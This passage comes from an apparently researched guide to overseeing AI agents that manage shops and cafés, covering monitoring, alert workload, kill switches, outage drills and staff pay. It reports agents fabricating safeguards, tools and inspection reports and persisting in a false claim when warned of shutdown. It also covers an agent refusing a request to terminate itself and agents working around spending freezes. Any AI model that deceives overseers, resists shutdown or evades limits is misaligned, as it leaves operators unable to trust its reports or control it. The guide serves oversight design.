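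The second and fourth rows are reconciliations, which compare two records that should agree. They only work if one of the records comes from a source other than the agent. Anyone matching Vendo's notes for the Fortune conference against the card payments each evening would have spotted the items wrongly listed as bought well before the last night. Lichtenberg reported that Petersson acknowledged the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by "a hundred things in parallel". The number of open requests is therefore a useful warning. If an agent normally has ten and now has sixty, a person should check on it before anything is late.

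Some mismatches between the rota and attendance will have innocent explanations, such as a swapped shift or a wrong clock, so an alert should lead to a question about what happened. Any consequences for the employee belong in a separate procedure with its own protections.

In the monthly policy review, someone compares each policy with the records it applies to. Asking the agent whether it is following its attendance policy is a poor substitute, because an agent that has forgotten the policy may well say yes. A small shop might have a dozen policies, which would probably take an hour or two to review.

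These checks cover only the duties someone thought to list, and staff will notice when others are neglected. The worker who called Luna "a damn near non-entity" had been at the shop from the start, and Pirate Wires found him less concerned about his colleague's dismissal than about Luna's failure to run the store profitably. An oversight model set up to detect rule-breaking probably would not have flagged that. Someone from the operator could ask the staff every week what their manager has left undone.

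### Why the agent's own reports are weak evidence

Letting the agent report on itself would be much less work, but its reports may be false. Andon Labs asks its vending agents every day to reflect on their goals and actions, and monitors their answers. Those agents sometimes told customers false things, often about the status of special orders. Andon Labs thinks most of these were mistakes, made because the correct information no longer fitted in the context window or because the agent had not used the tool that would have checked its claim. The agent usually apologised when someone pointed out the error. A few cases looked more like intentional deception.

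One agent made up a script for filling Amazon carts. When someone from Andon Labs doubted that the script existed, the agent said it ran on a separate server and so did not appear in the list of tools. Asked for details, it gave the tool's name, five input fields and the lifetime of its checkout links. When the person warned the agent that it might be shut down and asked if it was completely sure, it offered to stop using the script but did not admit that there wasn't one. A manager who judges honesty by detail would have grown more convinced with every answer, but checking the software's log of tool calls would have settled the matter in a minute.

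The agent with the invented pricing team claimed that the team's reviews were documented and regularly audited. In this case its written reasoning revealed the fabrication, because it had noted that it had no names to give before it made up four. An agent running on the same model was later asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist. It replied with a link, an inspection date and a list of findings, including that there were no fire hazards. It also said that it had emailed the PDF, although it had noted in its reasoning that it could not send email. The business was a vending machine in an office, so the false report was unlikely to get anyone hurt. In a shop with staff, an operator who accepted such a report would wrongly believe that somebody had checked for fire hazards.

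Each of the three agents described a safeguard that did not exist: a human click before payment, a two-person review and an inspection. Andon Labs' explanation is that agents make things up to please whoever is asking, and people who ask about safeguards generally hope to hear that they exist. An operator should therefore be most suspicious when an agent gives reassurances about its own controls.

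These examples come from 2025, two of them from a small model. Newer models may invent less, but they still invent some things. Before the shop opened in April 2026, Luna told a reporter by phone that it had ordered tea from a particular vendor, according to NBC News Clone's *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report. The shop sells no tea. Luna corrected itself by email within minutes and wrote that it struggles with "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure". In another email it claimed to have signed the lease. Petersson said that the text system was much more reliable than the voice system, and Andon Labs switched to written messages with Luna. Written messages also leave a record that people can check.

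An agent's report that something has gone wrong is still useful, because a person can usually check it in a few minutes and loses little if it is false. But an agent's report that everything is fine should never be enough to close an alert.

### What 42 alerts a day mean for staffing

Even a good monitor can produce more alerts than a small team can read. Suppose an agent produces 2,000 messages a day and 0.1 per cent of them need a person to act. The monitor catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other messages.

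- Messages that need action: 2,000 × 0.1% = 2
- Real problems caught: 2 × 90% = 1.8
- False alarms: 1,998 × 2% ≈ 40
- Alerts in total: about 42, of which about 2 are real

Only about one alert in 23 points to a real problem. The monitor wrongly flags just 2 per cent of harmless messages, but there are so many of these messages that false alerts far outnumber real ones. The monitor also misses one problem every five days on average.

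Reviewing 42 alerts a day at five minutes each takes three and a half hours, or about 25 hours over a seven-day week. That is well over half of a full-time job for a single shop. A reviewer who has just opened twenty false alarms is also likely to skim the next alert.

A monitor that catches more problems does little to reduce the operator's workload. Raising the catch rate from 90 to 99 per cent finds one extra problem every five or six days but doesn't reduce the number of alerts. Halving the false alarms cuts the day's alerts to about 22 and the reading time to under two hours. A second model could also check each alert using more of the history. If it discards 80 per cent of the false alarms and keeps 95 per cent of the real ones, about ten alerts a day reach a person, and one in six is real, but one more problem is missed roughly every eleven days. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations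 with Agents* describes AI agents that the company's security engineers started building in 2025 to investigate alerts.

Comparing records makes better use of staff time than either method. If the agent's notes show a purchase and the bank shows no payment, something is usually wrong, so nearly every alert is worth the five minutes it takes to check. An operator with little staff time should set up these comparisons first and add a message monitor later.

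The share of alerts that are real also depends on where the agent works. Andon Labs reports that at the AI and technology companies that hosted its vending machines, people tried to fool each deployment several times on most days, so a monitor there had many real attempts to detect. In a quiet gift shop, the same monitor would be just as accurate on each message, but a larger share of its alerts would be false because there would be fewer real attempts. The operator therefore has to measure this share again in each new business.

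The staffing problem gets worse as the number of businesses grows. Andon Labs' Y Combinator profile lists eight people in one version and ten in another. If the company had five businesses that each produced as many alerts as the invented one, reading them would take 17.5 hours a day, or about three full-time jobs. This gives some support to the profile's claim that safety from humans in the loop "is a mirage", at least when the humans' job is to read a stream of alerts, but it isn't an argument against having a person who answers the phone.

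### Who answers, and how fast

An escalation plan sets out who deals with a problem, how soon, and who takes over if that person does not respond. These response times would suit a small shop or café:

| Severity | Example | A person responds within | How the alert arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Someone could get hurt; money is leaving the account wrongly | 5 minutes, at any hour | Phone call to the person on call, then to a deputy |
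| Urgent | Nobody has come to open the shop; the agent has stopped working properly | 30 minutes during working hours | Phone call |
| Same day | A refund is overdue; a supplier can still cancel a wrong order | 4 hours during working hours | Message |
| Routine | A small mismatch between records | The next working day | Daily list |

If somebody is in danger, staff should of course call the emergency services before they call the operator.

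One named person should be on call whenever the agent is working, including at night for an agent like Luna. With four people, each would be on call one week in four, which most people can stand if only emergencies wake them. Forty-two phone calls a day would lead most people to switch the phone off. A business abroad also needs someone in a nearby time zone, since a morning delivery in Stockholm comes late in the evening San Francisco time.

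The person on call needs access to the logs, the staff's phone numbers and the authority to reverse a decision or, if necessary, stop the agent. They also need enough time to review alerts. On Slack's security team, this is the engineers' primary responsibility during on-call shifts. In a start-up, the person on call is probably also writing software, and will leave the alerts until it is finished.

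Severity should depend on what has happened, because an agent's tone is a poor guide to it. The vending business's AI chief executive wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" when staff had not yet answered some refund requests, which needed attention the same day. But the language also warranted its own alert, because Andon Labs found that such escalation grows as models read their own and each other's messages, and that in extreme cases the agents stop using their tools efficiently. Someone needed to pay the refunds within a few hours, and someone needed to look at the agent straight away. An automatic acknowledgement with a time for the reply might have kept the language from escalating, since the agent had recorded the silence as "permanent".

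The lightest intervention is often enough. Andon Labs reports that reminding an agent of its profit goal, and asking it to consider whether its plan is feasible, helps offset customers' demands. If that fails, a person can correct the agent's notes, undo the action or take over the task. Whoever steps in should record what they did, or the operator will later credit the agent with a decision that a person prompted.

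A company that studies its agents also has a reason not to intervene. Andon Labs tries to be as hands-off as possible at the shop, according to NBC News Clone, and an early reminder would prevent it from learning what Luna would have done alone. Waiting is reasonable while it harms only the company. Once the delay harms a customer, a supplier or a member of staff, the person on call should step in and accept the loss to the research. Agreeing on this beforehand helps, because a researcher watching an interesting failure will be tempted to let it run another day.

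Staff and customers need their own way to reach a person. One worker at Andon Market phones the engineers when he thinks a situation needs a human. His judgement is probably more useful than most monitors, because he can see the shop. But this depends on his having the right number and on an engineer picking up. The operator should post the on-call number behind the counter and tell staff that they may ring it without asking the agent first. Luna once saw on the security camera's stills that an employee was using a phone in a quiet hour, and it tightened the handbook's rules on phone use. The operator should therefore make clear that calling for help doesn't break those rules.

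Customers had even less choice when the shop opened, because its corded phone connected them to Luna, even if their complaint was about Luna. The painter of the shop's mural, who did not know at first that the client was an AI, asked NBC News for anonymity out of fear that Luna might retaliate. People with that fear will not complain through a channel that the agent can read, whether or not it would retaliate. The phone number on the receipt and in the first email to a contractor should reach a person directly, and the operator should keep the record of calls where the agent cannot access it. The calls also give the operator an easy way to check its monitoring, since many of them will be about problems that raised no alert.

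## Stopping the AI and running the business without it

The person on call sometimes has to stop the agent completely, and the agent can also go offline without warning if its software crashes or its model supplier has an outage. Staff still have to open the shop, serve customers and accept deliveries. The operator therefore needs a way to stop the agent immediately and a way for people to run the business without it.

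### Cutting the agent off

An agent's model depends on ordinary software to bring it messages and carry out its requests. If a person halts this software, the model can no longer act, whether or not it would have agreed to stop. A message telling the agent to stop is much less reliable, because the agent may misread it, overlook it or decide that the sender lacks the authority to give the order. Staff can use Slack to correct an order of candles, but to stop the agent completely they need a switch that it cannot reach.

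The switch also has to halt every agent in the business. According to Lichtenberg, each Andon Labs business has a lead agent and sub-agents that handle purchasing, customer messages and logistics. If someone halts only the lead agent, the purchasing agent may keep following its last instructions.

Any one person on the operator's list should be able to order a stop. The list could include the person on call, a deputy and whoever is in charge of the shop floor. A mistaken stop would cost Andon Market little. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts its takings at about $20,000 in roughly five months, or around $130 a day, so a needless day offline would lose about that much even if nobody sold anything by hand. Hesitating can cost far more, since the vending agent that gave away $49,000 of store credit did so in a single conversation. Staff should know that nobody will blame them for an unnecessary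 stop.

Whoever orders the stop presses the switch and then makes three cuts before trying to find the cause. The cuts are necessary even if the switch works, because a bank or an email provider can still send payments and messages that the agent has already scheduled.

1. Freeze the agent's card and block its access to the bank account. Money comes first because it is hard to get back, and the card issuer's own app works even if the operator's software is down.
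2. Hold outgoing email, calls, texts and social media posts. Incoming messages should keep arriving so that a person can read them.
3. Change the passwords and cancel the access keys for supplier accounts, the website, the rota and the cameras. The person should also end any open sessions, because a new password may not log the agent out.

Wages should continue during the freeze, paid from a reserve that it does not touch. Bills for the alarm, the electricity and the shop's phone line should be on a different card from the agent's, or the freeze will eventually cut off those services. Goods that the shop has paid for will still arrive, and customers who have paid will still expect theirs. Someone should cancel unwanted orders that haven't been paid for before the suppliers' deadlines, and check for pending applications. Luna has applied for credit, according to bzh.life, and a lender could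 approve an application after the agent is offline.

A named person should tell staff by phone or text that the AI has been stopped. If the news came from the agent's own account, staff could not be sure who was in charge. A short message is enough: "Luna is switched off. Your shifts and pay stay the same. Take instructions from me until I call again, and ignore anything from Luna."

Restarting should be harder than stopping, and a second person should agree to it. Before the agent comes back:

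- Someone has found the cause, or has taken away the access that let the agent do damage.
- Staff have entered the sales, deliveries and promises they made by hand into the agent's records. Otherwise it may reorder stock that has already arrived.
- A person has gone through the inbox and marked what is settled.
- Someone has tried a forbidden payment, and the software has blocked it.

The first condition allows a restart without a full explanation because there may never be one. Anthropic did not find out why Claudius claimed to wear a blue blazer, or why it stopped doing so. An operator that can't explain a failure can still bring the agent back with less money and fewer tools. Whether or not it can explain the failure, the operator should restore the old approval gates for a week or two.

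### Stopping only part of the agent's work

Many problems don't justify shutting down the whole agent. If it is ordering too much bread, for example, a person can freeze its purchases while it keeps answering customers.

| Problem | What to cut | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated or oversized orders | Card payments and new orders | Serve customers, plan shifts |
| False statements to outsiders | Outgoing email and calls | Serve customers in the shop, message staff |
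| Reckless discounts or store credit | Changing prices and issuing credit | Sell at listed prices |
| Contradictory instructions to staff | Messages to staff and changes to the rota | Buy stock, serve customers |
| Nobody knows what is wrong | Everything | Nothing |

An agent under a partial stop, as under any single limit, may look for another way to finish the task. Mona has already asked café staff to pay business expenses with their own credit cards, and an agent with a frozen card has more reason to ask. Whoever freezes the card should warn the staff at the same time. If the agent tries to get around the partial stop, the person on call should switch it off completely.

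### The agent that refused to terminate itself

In the trial before Fortune's June 2026 conference, a Fortune staff member asked the purchasing agent Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused. The refusal gave Petersson pause, and he speculated with a smile about a "self-preservation instinct".

Vendo may simply have refused because the request came from a customer, in a session where Fortune's staff were trying to break the agent. A human shop manager would also refuse to resign at a customer's request. If Vendo had obeyed, anyone with access to the chat could have shut down the business. Refusing was probably right, but Vendo should also have passed the message on, since a customer who asks for a human may have a good reason.

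Resisting the operator would be much more serious. It would mean that someone on the operator's list gave the order through a verified channel and the agent refused, stalled or worked around it, for instance by scheduling tasks to run after the stop. Lichtenberg describes no attempt by Andon Labs to stop Vendo, so the trial gives almost no evidence of how Vendo would have treated such an order. The company could find out by sending the same request from a verified account. If Vendo refused that too, the self-preservation explanation would deserve more attention, as would the possibility that Vendo had misunderstood who was in charge.

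Andon Labs wrote in its 2025 safety report that it had seen no agent refuse maintenance or shutdown. Vendo's refusal does not contradict this, because the statement is about the operator's orders. The statement is only mildly reassuring, because it covers seven vending machines and older models, and the report doesn't say how often anyone shut an agent down. Even thirty shutdowns without a refusal would be compatible with a refusal rate as high as one in ten, by the same rule of thumb that applies to approval gates.

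An operator with a proper off switch can open a shop without first settling whether the agent would stop willingly. The operator should test the switch mid-task, without warning the agent, and check the bank account and outbox an hour later. The shop's safety shouldn't depend on the agent's willingness to stop, but that willingness is still worth knowing about because an agent that resists its operator may cause other trouble.

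### The outage at Andon Market

The Next Web reports that John Torous and Jill Noorily, from the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy two mugs at Andon Market in June 2026. Customers order from Luna over the shop's corded phone, but Luna was offline. The employee on duty could not take cash, a card, PayPal or Venmo, because nobody had authorised them to.

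The visitors then spent about two weeks trying to buy the mugs by email. Payment links failed, Luna's instructions contradicted each other, and sometimes Luna did not reply. The mugs finally arrived broken. Torous and Noorily concluded that capability and reliability are different.

This second-hand account covers a single purchase and omits why Luna was offline and for how long. But unlike most accounts of failures at the shop, which come from Andon Labs, it came from customers.

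The shop was open, with the mugs, an employee and a way to take cards all in place. NBC News reported in April, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, that Luna asks what the customer is buying and then creates the transaction on a nearby iPad with a card payment system. To make the sale, the employee still needed permission and perhaps a login. Andon Labs could have fixed this beforehand with a page of written instructions.

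The two weeks of email are a separate failure. Luna was evidently back for at least some of that time, but the sale still wasn't completed. An order that starts during an outage falls outside the normal routine, so the agent may have no record of it or may resume it at the wrong point. The employee should have been able to write down the visitors' names and what they wanted, and a person at Andon Labs could then have taken the payment. After any outage, a named person should finish the leftover business before giving the agent new work.

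The shop should prepare for outages more for the employee's sake than to avoid losing sales. The employee had to turn customers away from a shop full of goods and could do nothing about it. A longer outage could also leave them without a rota, a way to report a fault or anyone to ask about pay. Lost sales would not justify much preparation, because the shop takes $130 a day, about a quarter of the $500 that Luna calculated it needed to break even, according to bzh.life.

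### What people need to run the shop by hand

Manual operation means running the business with people alone while the agent is offline or stopped. For each job the agent normally does, people need either a way to do it themselves or a decision that it can wait. Bookkeeping can wait a week, but people need to be able to open the door and make sales straight away.

Staff may have trouble getting into the shop and its accounts without the agent. Luna arranged the shop's ADT security system and registered the business for rubbish and recycling collection, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), which cites the television station KRON4. If an agent signs up for a service with its own email address and phone number, password resets and alarm calls go to that address and number. A person at the operator should own each account,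 and the shift lead should have a key and an alarm code that work without the agent.

Staff then need a way to take payment. A card reader they can log in to themselves is enough for most sales, with a cash float in case the internet is also down. They can write down the time, item, price and payment method for each sale on paper, and someone can enter the sales in the books later.

They also need the shop's own price list, printed every week, because its prices can differ from those elsewhere. Luna charges $48 for *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, which normally sells for $25, according to etailment. A clerk who looked up the usual price during an outage would undercharge by $23.

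The Next Web reports that Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask if someone could come in. SFist described what is probably the same incident as a failure to schedule anyone for opening day. A printed copy would replace a lost rota, but only an earlier check would reveal that Luna had never scheduled anyone, so the shop should have both. It should keep everyone's phone numbers with the printed rota, since an employee with the day off may not read email until the evening. The same folder should list suppliers, their order deadlines and the deliveries due that week.

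Written authority was what the employee lacked in June. It can fit on a card next to the till:

- If the agent has not answered for ten minutes, staff may sell anything at the listed price and take cash or cards.
- They may refund up to $50 and must write down the reason.
- They may close the shop if they feel unsafe or cannot lock up properly, and they still get paid for the shift.
- For anything else, they phone the person on call.

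The limits here are only examples. Someone at the operator should sign the card, so an employee who follows it doesn't have to justify the decision to Luna afterwards.

People also have to know how to do the work, and they forget tasks they never do. A clerk could work at Andon Market for a year without placing an order or closing the till. The operator can keep staff in practice by having them do one of the agent's jobs by hand each week, such as ordering from a regular supplier. This takes some of the time that the agent was meant to save. The café is better prepared to run without the agent, because its baristas already make everything it sells and know what is running low.

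### Depending on a model supplier

Andon Labs can keep copies of Luna's instructions, records and tools, but the model that uses them belongs to Anthropic, which can have an outage, raise its prices, or suspend or retire the model. Price alone could determine whether the shop survives, since etailment reports that the model cost about $20,000 over roughly the shop's first five months, as much as the shop took in. The Stockholm café uses Google's Gemini, so an outage at Anthropic should not affect it. But both businesses run on Andon Labs' Pion platform, so a fault there could stop both.

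An AI manager's model can change even if the supplier hasn't withdrawn the old one. Luna has run on at least three models in its first five months. It opened on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and News Anyway reports that it was on Claude Fable 5 during an incident in July. Andon Labs' post of 14 August says Luna was running Claude Opus 4.8 when it decided to dismiss an employee. The Next Web still named Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs is in a better position to know.

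Staff had a manager called Luna throughout. A new model can read the same instructions differently, spend more freely or ask for help less often, and it may also treat people differently. According to etailment, Petersson welcomes Luna's friendliness towards employees but points to tests in which more ruthless models made more profit. An operator that picks its next model by profit could therefore give its staff a harsher manager overnight without changing any policy. It should tell staff the date of any model change, bring back the approval gates and test the new model on some past situations before using it.

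Sometimes the supplier's own safeguards switch a request to another model. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* explains that Fable 5 can block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and send it to Opus 4.8. The user gets a notice, and Anthropic says the switch happens in under 5 per cent of sessions. A gift shop will rarely touch these subjects, though it might ask about cleaning chemicals. Forrester notes that customers depend on this safeguard but do not control it. The operator can at least log the notices, so that it knows which model made a decision.

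The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025, requires them to plan for this kind of dependence. They must have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions, with documented plans that they test and review. They must consider what they would do if a supplier failed or its service got worse, and identify alternatives and a way to move their data.

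A shop can do most of that. It can write its plan before anything goes wrong, keep its own copy of the stock list and the agent's notes, and test whether they are usable. Treating declining quality as a reason to leave is especially useful, because a new model that gives worse answers will not trigger an outage alarm.

DORA does not apply to a gift shop. A large bank can negotiate a notice period and the supplier's help with switching, while a small business usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. But a gift shop can go back to a cash box the same morning or close for the day, whereas a bank could hardly process its payments on paper. A shop should therefore plan for its own staff to take over before it turns to another supplier.

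A second AI model is still useful for longer outages, but it won't help if the fault lies in the operator's own software. It would also take over unfinished work with no track record in this shop, so it should start with small spending limits and need approval for most decisions.

### An outage drill for a small shop

A drill shows whether the folder, logins and phone numbers work while there is still time to fix them. It needs a quiet morning, two clerks, the person on call and a colleague who plays a customer. The clerks should know it is a drill and nobody is grading them, but the AI agent should get no warning.

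All the times in this plan are illustrative, and an operator should replace them after its first attempt.

| Minutes from the start | What people do | Sign that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | The person on call halts the agent, freezes its card and holds outgoing messages | A small test payment fails, and a test email stays in the outbox |
| By 5 | They phone the clerks and say who is in charge | Both clerks can name that person |
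| By 15 | The "customer" buys a mug with cash and another with a card | The prices match the list, and both sales are on the paper sheet |
| By 20 | The "customer" returns one mug | The clerk gives a refund without phoning anyone |
| By 30 | A clerk uses the printed rota to phone whoever works the next shift | That person answers and confirms the time |
| By 40 | The person on call phones a supplier about the next delivery, without using the agent's email | The supplier confirms what is coming and when |
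| By 50 | They check the next wage payment | It will go out with the agent's card still frozen |
| By 90 | They update the records, go through the inbox, test the limits and agree on the restart with a second person | The agent's stock count is one mug lower, and it has not repeated an old order |

If a step takes twice its target time, the person on call helps and writes down what was missing. A real emergency or customer ends the drill at once.

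The drill is cheap. One of Andon Market's first employees took the job at $24 an hour, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026). At that rate, paying two clerks for two hours costs $96 before payroll taxes. The drill also takes up the time of the person on call and the colleague.

A shop could repeat the drill every three months and after any change of model, till or shift lead. The next drill should put a different clerk at the till, preferably the newest, and start with the shift lead out of the building.

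## Employing and paying people who take instructions from an AI

An AI agent can choose a clerk, plan the clerk's shifts and decide what goes in the shop window, but it cannot be the clerk's employer. California's Labor Code counts human beings, companies, partnerships and other organisations as persons under the state's employment rules, but it does not list software. An employer also has to register for payroll taxes, insure staff against injuries at work and have property that a court can seize if it doesn't pay. Luna can use a bank account, but the money in it belongs to Andon Labs.

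Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then leave it without any human owners. Even if courts accepted this, the company rather than the program would be the employer. If the company ran out of money, staff would have nobody else to pursue.

When a company is the employer, the agent's instructions to staff count as the company's own. If Luna asks a clerk to stay an extra hour, the company owes wages for that hour, and it would have trouble arguing that nobody there knew about the extra work.

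Staff need to know which company employs them. Andon Labs says it employs everyone at the shop and, according to SFist, told Business Insider that it pays them. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore instead names Andon Market as the employer, and News Anyway describes the shop as a subsidiary of Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs owns outright. Andon Labs is the better authority on its own contracts, but the difference would matter if the shop ran out of money, because a parent company is not automatically liable for its subsidiary's debts. The clerks can check their payslips, which by California law must give the employer's legal name and address. A court might also hold Andon Labs responsible even if the payslips name another company, because California can treat any company that directly or indirectly controls wages, hours or working conditions as an employer.

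### What "guaranteed pay" can mean

Suppose a clerk on $24 an hour expects 40 hours of work one week, but the agent schedules only 20. The clerk's pay for that week depends on what the employer has guaranteed.

| What the employer guarantees | What the clerk gets that week | What Andon Labs' pledge says about it |
|---|---|---|
| A wage rate | $480 | Wages are "fair", with no figure |
| A number of hours | $960 | Nothing |
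| Payment even if the business has no money | The sum the contract promises, even if the shop's account is empty | Andon Labs is the employer, with no mention of a reserve |

The pay rate is the easiest of these to check. One of the shop's first employees took the job at $24 an hour, well above San Francisco's minimum wage ($19.18 from July 2025). That is one person's rate, and the company could pay the next clerk less without breaking the pledge.

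The hours are less clear. Fortune describes the shop's first two employees as full-time, but Pirate Wires interviewed one who had worked there part-time from the start. According to bzh.life, people at Andon Labs sort out the pay when Luna cancels a shift, but that leaves open whether the clerk gets all of it. If a clerk turns up and finds no work, California generally requires the employer to pay for half the shift, with a minimum of two hours and a maximum of four. If the agent cancels the shift the day before, the employer usually owes nothing unless it has promised to pay.

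The most valuable guarantee is that staff get paid whether or not the shop has money, and the law already provides part of it. A company owes wages for work done even if the business makes a loss, but it may be unable to pay them if it runs out of cash. In an American bankruptcy, unpaid wages rank ahead of most other unsecured debts, up to $17,150 per person, which only helps if there is something left to share out. Sweden has a state scheme that pays the staff of bankrupt employers up to a ceiling, so the baristas in Stockholm are probably better protected on this point than the clerks in San Francisco.

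### Keeping wages away from the agent

An operator should not count on an agent to earn its staff's wages. In its 2025 safety report, Andon Labs wrote that none of its vending agents had made a meaningful profit, despite regular intervention from its team. An agent that buys candles from the same account that pays the clerks could spend next Friday's wages without breaking any rule. People should run the payroll instead:

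1. Staff record their own hours in a system that the agent can read but not edit.
2. A person compares the hours with the rota and asks the clerk about any mismatch.
3. A payroll service pays the wages on a fixed date, from an account that the agent cannot use.
4. Staff take questions about pay to a named person.

This would also have prevented two smaller incidents at the shop. In one, Luna posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. An agent doesn't need salary data to plan shifts, and it can't leak data it has never seen. In the other, a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her wages. Luna offered to send the cash by Venmo, a payment app, although it had no Venmo account. The worker could have relied on money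 that Luna had no way to send.

If a manager agrees to a raise, the employee will reasonably expect to see it in the next payslip, and may have grounds to claim it. The operator should tell staff from the start that only a named person can change their pay. If the agent promises a raise anyway, the operator should honour or correct the promise the same day.

The wage reserve covers the weeks when something has gone wrong. An illustrative reserve for two full-time clerks over 12 weeks looks like this:

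| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 2 clerks × 40 hours × $24 × 12 weeks | $23,040 |
| Payroll taxes and insurance | 10% of wages (an assumption) | $2,304 |
| Total | | $25,344 |

That comes to $2,112 a week, and the whole reserve would have taken about a quarter of Luna's starting budget. The operator should keep the last four weeks of the reserve, $8,448, for notice pay only. If it runs out of other money, it has eight weeks to find more. If it hasn't found any by then, it must give notice while it can still pay for the notice period.

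Most employers in California can end a job without notice, and the state's advance-warning law for mass layoffs covers only much larger workplaces, so notice pay there needs a written promise. California does require employers to pay everything they owe on the day they dismiss someone, so the money has to be available at once. Sweden requires at least a month's paid notice, and the minimum rises with length of service, so a Swedish employer's reserve should grow as its staff stay longer.

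Where the wage reserve is held matters as much as its size. A separate account protects it from the AI agent, but the operator's other creditors can still claim the money if the operator goes bankrupt. A trust account for the staff is safer but costs more to set up. For a single shop, a reasonable start would be a separate account that requires two people to approve any payment other than wages.

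### How long Andon Market's money lasts

The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March 2026 to $61,186 five months later, according to TIME's reporting in Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. At that rate, about $7,760 a month, the remaining money would run out in just under eight months, around April 2027.

Entrepreneur reports instead that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months, which would leave only $38,000. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* gives the same figure. Both probably mistook the money left for the money lost, since the shop's monitors still showed about $60,000 in September.

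The account can't be covering all the shop's costs, so the eight months don't mean that wages are safe until April. Etailment reported that the shop took in about $20,000 over roughly those five months. If all of that went into the account and the balance still fell by $38,814, about $58,800 went out. Rent for five months comes to $37,500, and etailment put the cost of the AI model at another $20,000. That leaves $1,300 for stock, painters, shelves and staff, while one full-time clerk on $24 an hour earns $960 a week.

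Andon Labs must therefore be paying at least one of the large bills from somewhere else. This is most likely the wages, since Andon Labs says it is the employer, but it could also be the rent or the model. If the wages are paid separately, as they should be, staff needn't worry when the balance on the monitor falls. If Andon Labs added the wages of two full-time clerks to the costs this account already covers, the $61,186 would last a little over three and a half months.

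Andon Labs' finances matter more to the clerks than the shop's balance does. The founders plan to keep the shop open for the full three-year lease, according to Entrepreneur. Over that time, two full-time clerks would cost about $300,000 before taxes, more than the $270,000 rent. A landlord with a signed lease can claim rent for the full term, but the clerks have no known contract for three years of work.

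### Leave, late messages and a month without a day off

Andon Labs described four months of AI management at its two businesses in a post of 14 August 2026, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*. The Hustle sums up how the company and its employees see the AI managers as "kind, but sometimes dumb". Entrepreneur reports that the AI manager Luna approved every request for time off, including last-minute ones that left the shop with no staff and forced it to close.

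These closures cost the business only around $130 a day in lost takings. The benefit to staff depends on whether the leave was paid. California requires employers to offer at least 40 hours or five days of paid sick leave a year, but it doesn't require paid holiday. If an agent approves unlimited unpaid leave, staff gain only flexibility, and a full-time clerk on $24 an hour loses $192 for each day off.

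The agent could approve leave by itself whenever another clerk is on the rota. If no other clerk is, a person should look for cover or decide to close. Sick leave should never wait for this, and the operator should not make employees find their own replacements.

An agent that agrees to everything can also let employees work too much. Luna approved a plan for an employee to work every day in May, and people at Andon Labs reversed it. A month without a day off is exhausting, and a manager should at least ask whether the employee has thought it through. An employee might well want such a schedule for the pay. Under California's overtime rules, someone earning $24 an hour would make $1,536 for a week of seven eight-hour shifts, compared with $960 for five.

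Luna may not have broken California's day-of-rest law. The Labor Code entitles employees to one day's rest in seven and forbids an employer to "cause" them to work more than six days in seven. The California Supreme Court explained both rules in *Mendoza v. Nordstrom* (2017). The case involved department store staff, one of whom had worked long stretches without a day off after supervisors or colleagues asked him to fill in.

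The court decided that the day of rest belongs to each workweek, so someone can lawfully work more than six days in a row if the run crosses from one week into the next. This wouldn't make the plan for May lawful, because May 2026 contains four whole workweeks, whether the shop's week starts on Sunday or Monday, and the employee would have had no rest day in any of them. The law also has an exception for short hours, but the court said it cannot apply in a week when any shift runs over six hours. Another exception lets some employers postpone rest days to later in the same month, but that would be impossible if the employee worked every day of the month.

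The word "cause" is a bigger problem for the claim. According to the court, an employer must tell employees about their right to rest and stay neutral about whether they use it. An employer breaks the law by encouraging someone to give up the day, but not by merely allowing it. If a clerk who knew about the right asked for the extra shifts, Luna could lawfully approve them. If Luna suggested them, or the clerk had never heard of the right, Andon Labs would have been at serious risk of breaking the law. The claim is unproven because the approval alone doesn't show which of these happened, and because people reversed the plan, so the clerk may never have worked a full week without rest.

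Andon Labs' staff were right to intervene. Rota software can refuse a seventh shift in any workweek until the clerk has confirmed in writing that they know their rights and a human has approved the shift.

Messages outside shifts can also add to working time. Luna regularly contacted staff late at night and at weekends, according to Entrepreneur. An AI agent can send messages at any hour unless its software prevents it. Reading and answering them is work for a clerk on an hourly wage, and California employers generally have to pay for small amounts of work that happen regularly. In Sweden, employees are normally entitled to 11 consecutive hours of rest each day and 36 consecutive hours each week, so the 5 a.m. delivery that brought in a barista on his day off could have caused a legal problem. The simplest remedy is for the messaging software to hold anything that isn't urgent until the person's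 next shift.

### Cameras, and a clerk who could not leave

Success also reports that Luna's stricter rule on phones came from camera footage of one employee during a slow hour. Many shops have cameras, but owners usually look at the recordings only after a theft. An agent can review every still for very little money, so a camera that used to record an occasional crime can be used to supervise staff constantly. Staff may not notice the change, because the camera has not moved.

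Luna also used a camera to check on a clerk who was working alone in the shop. When the clerk messaged about going out briefly, Luna replied, "STOP, please do not leave", and offered to handle the matter remotely, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* At 16:10 Luna saw through the front-door camera that the shop was empty and the door was open.

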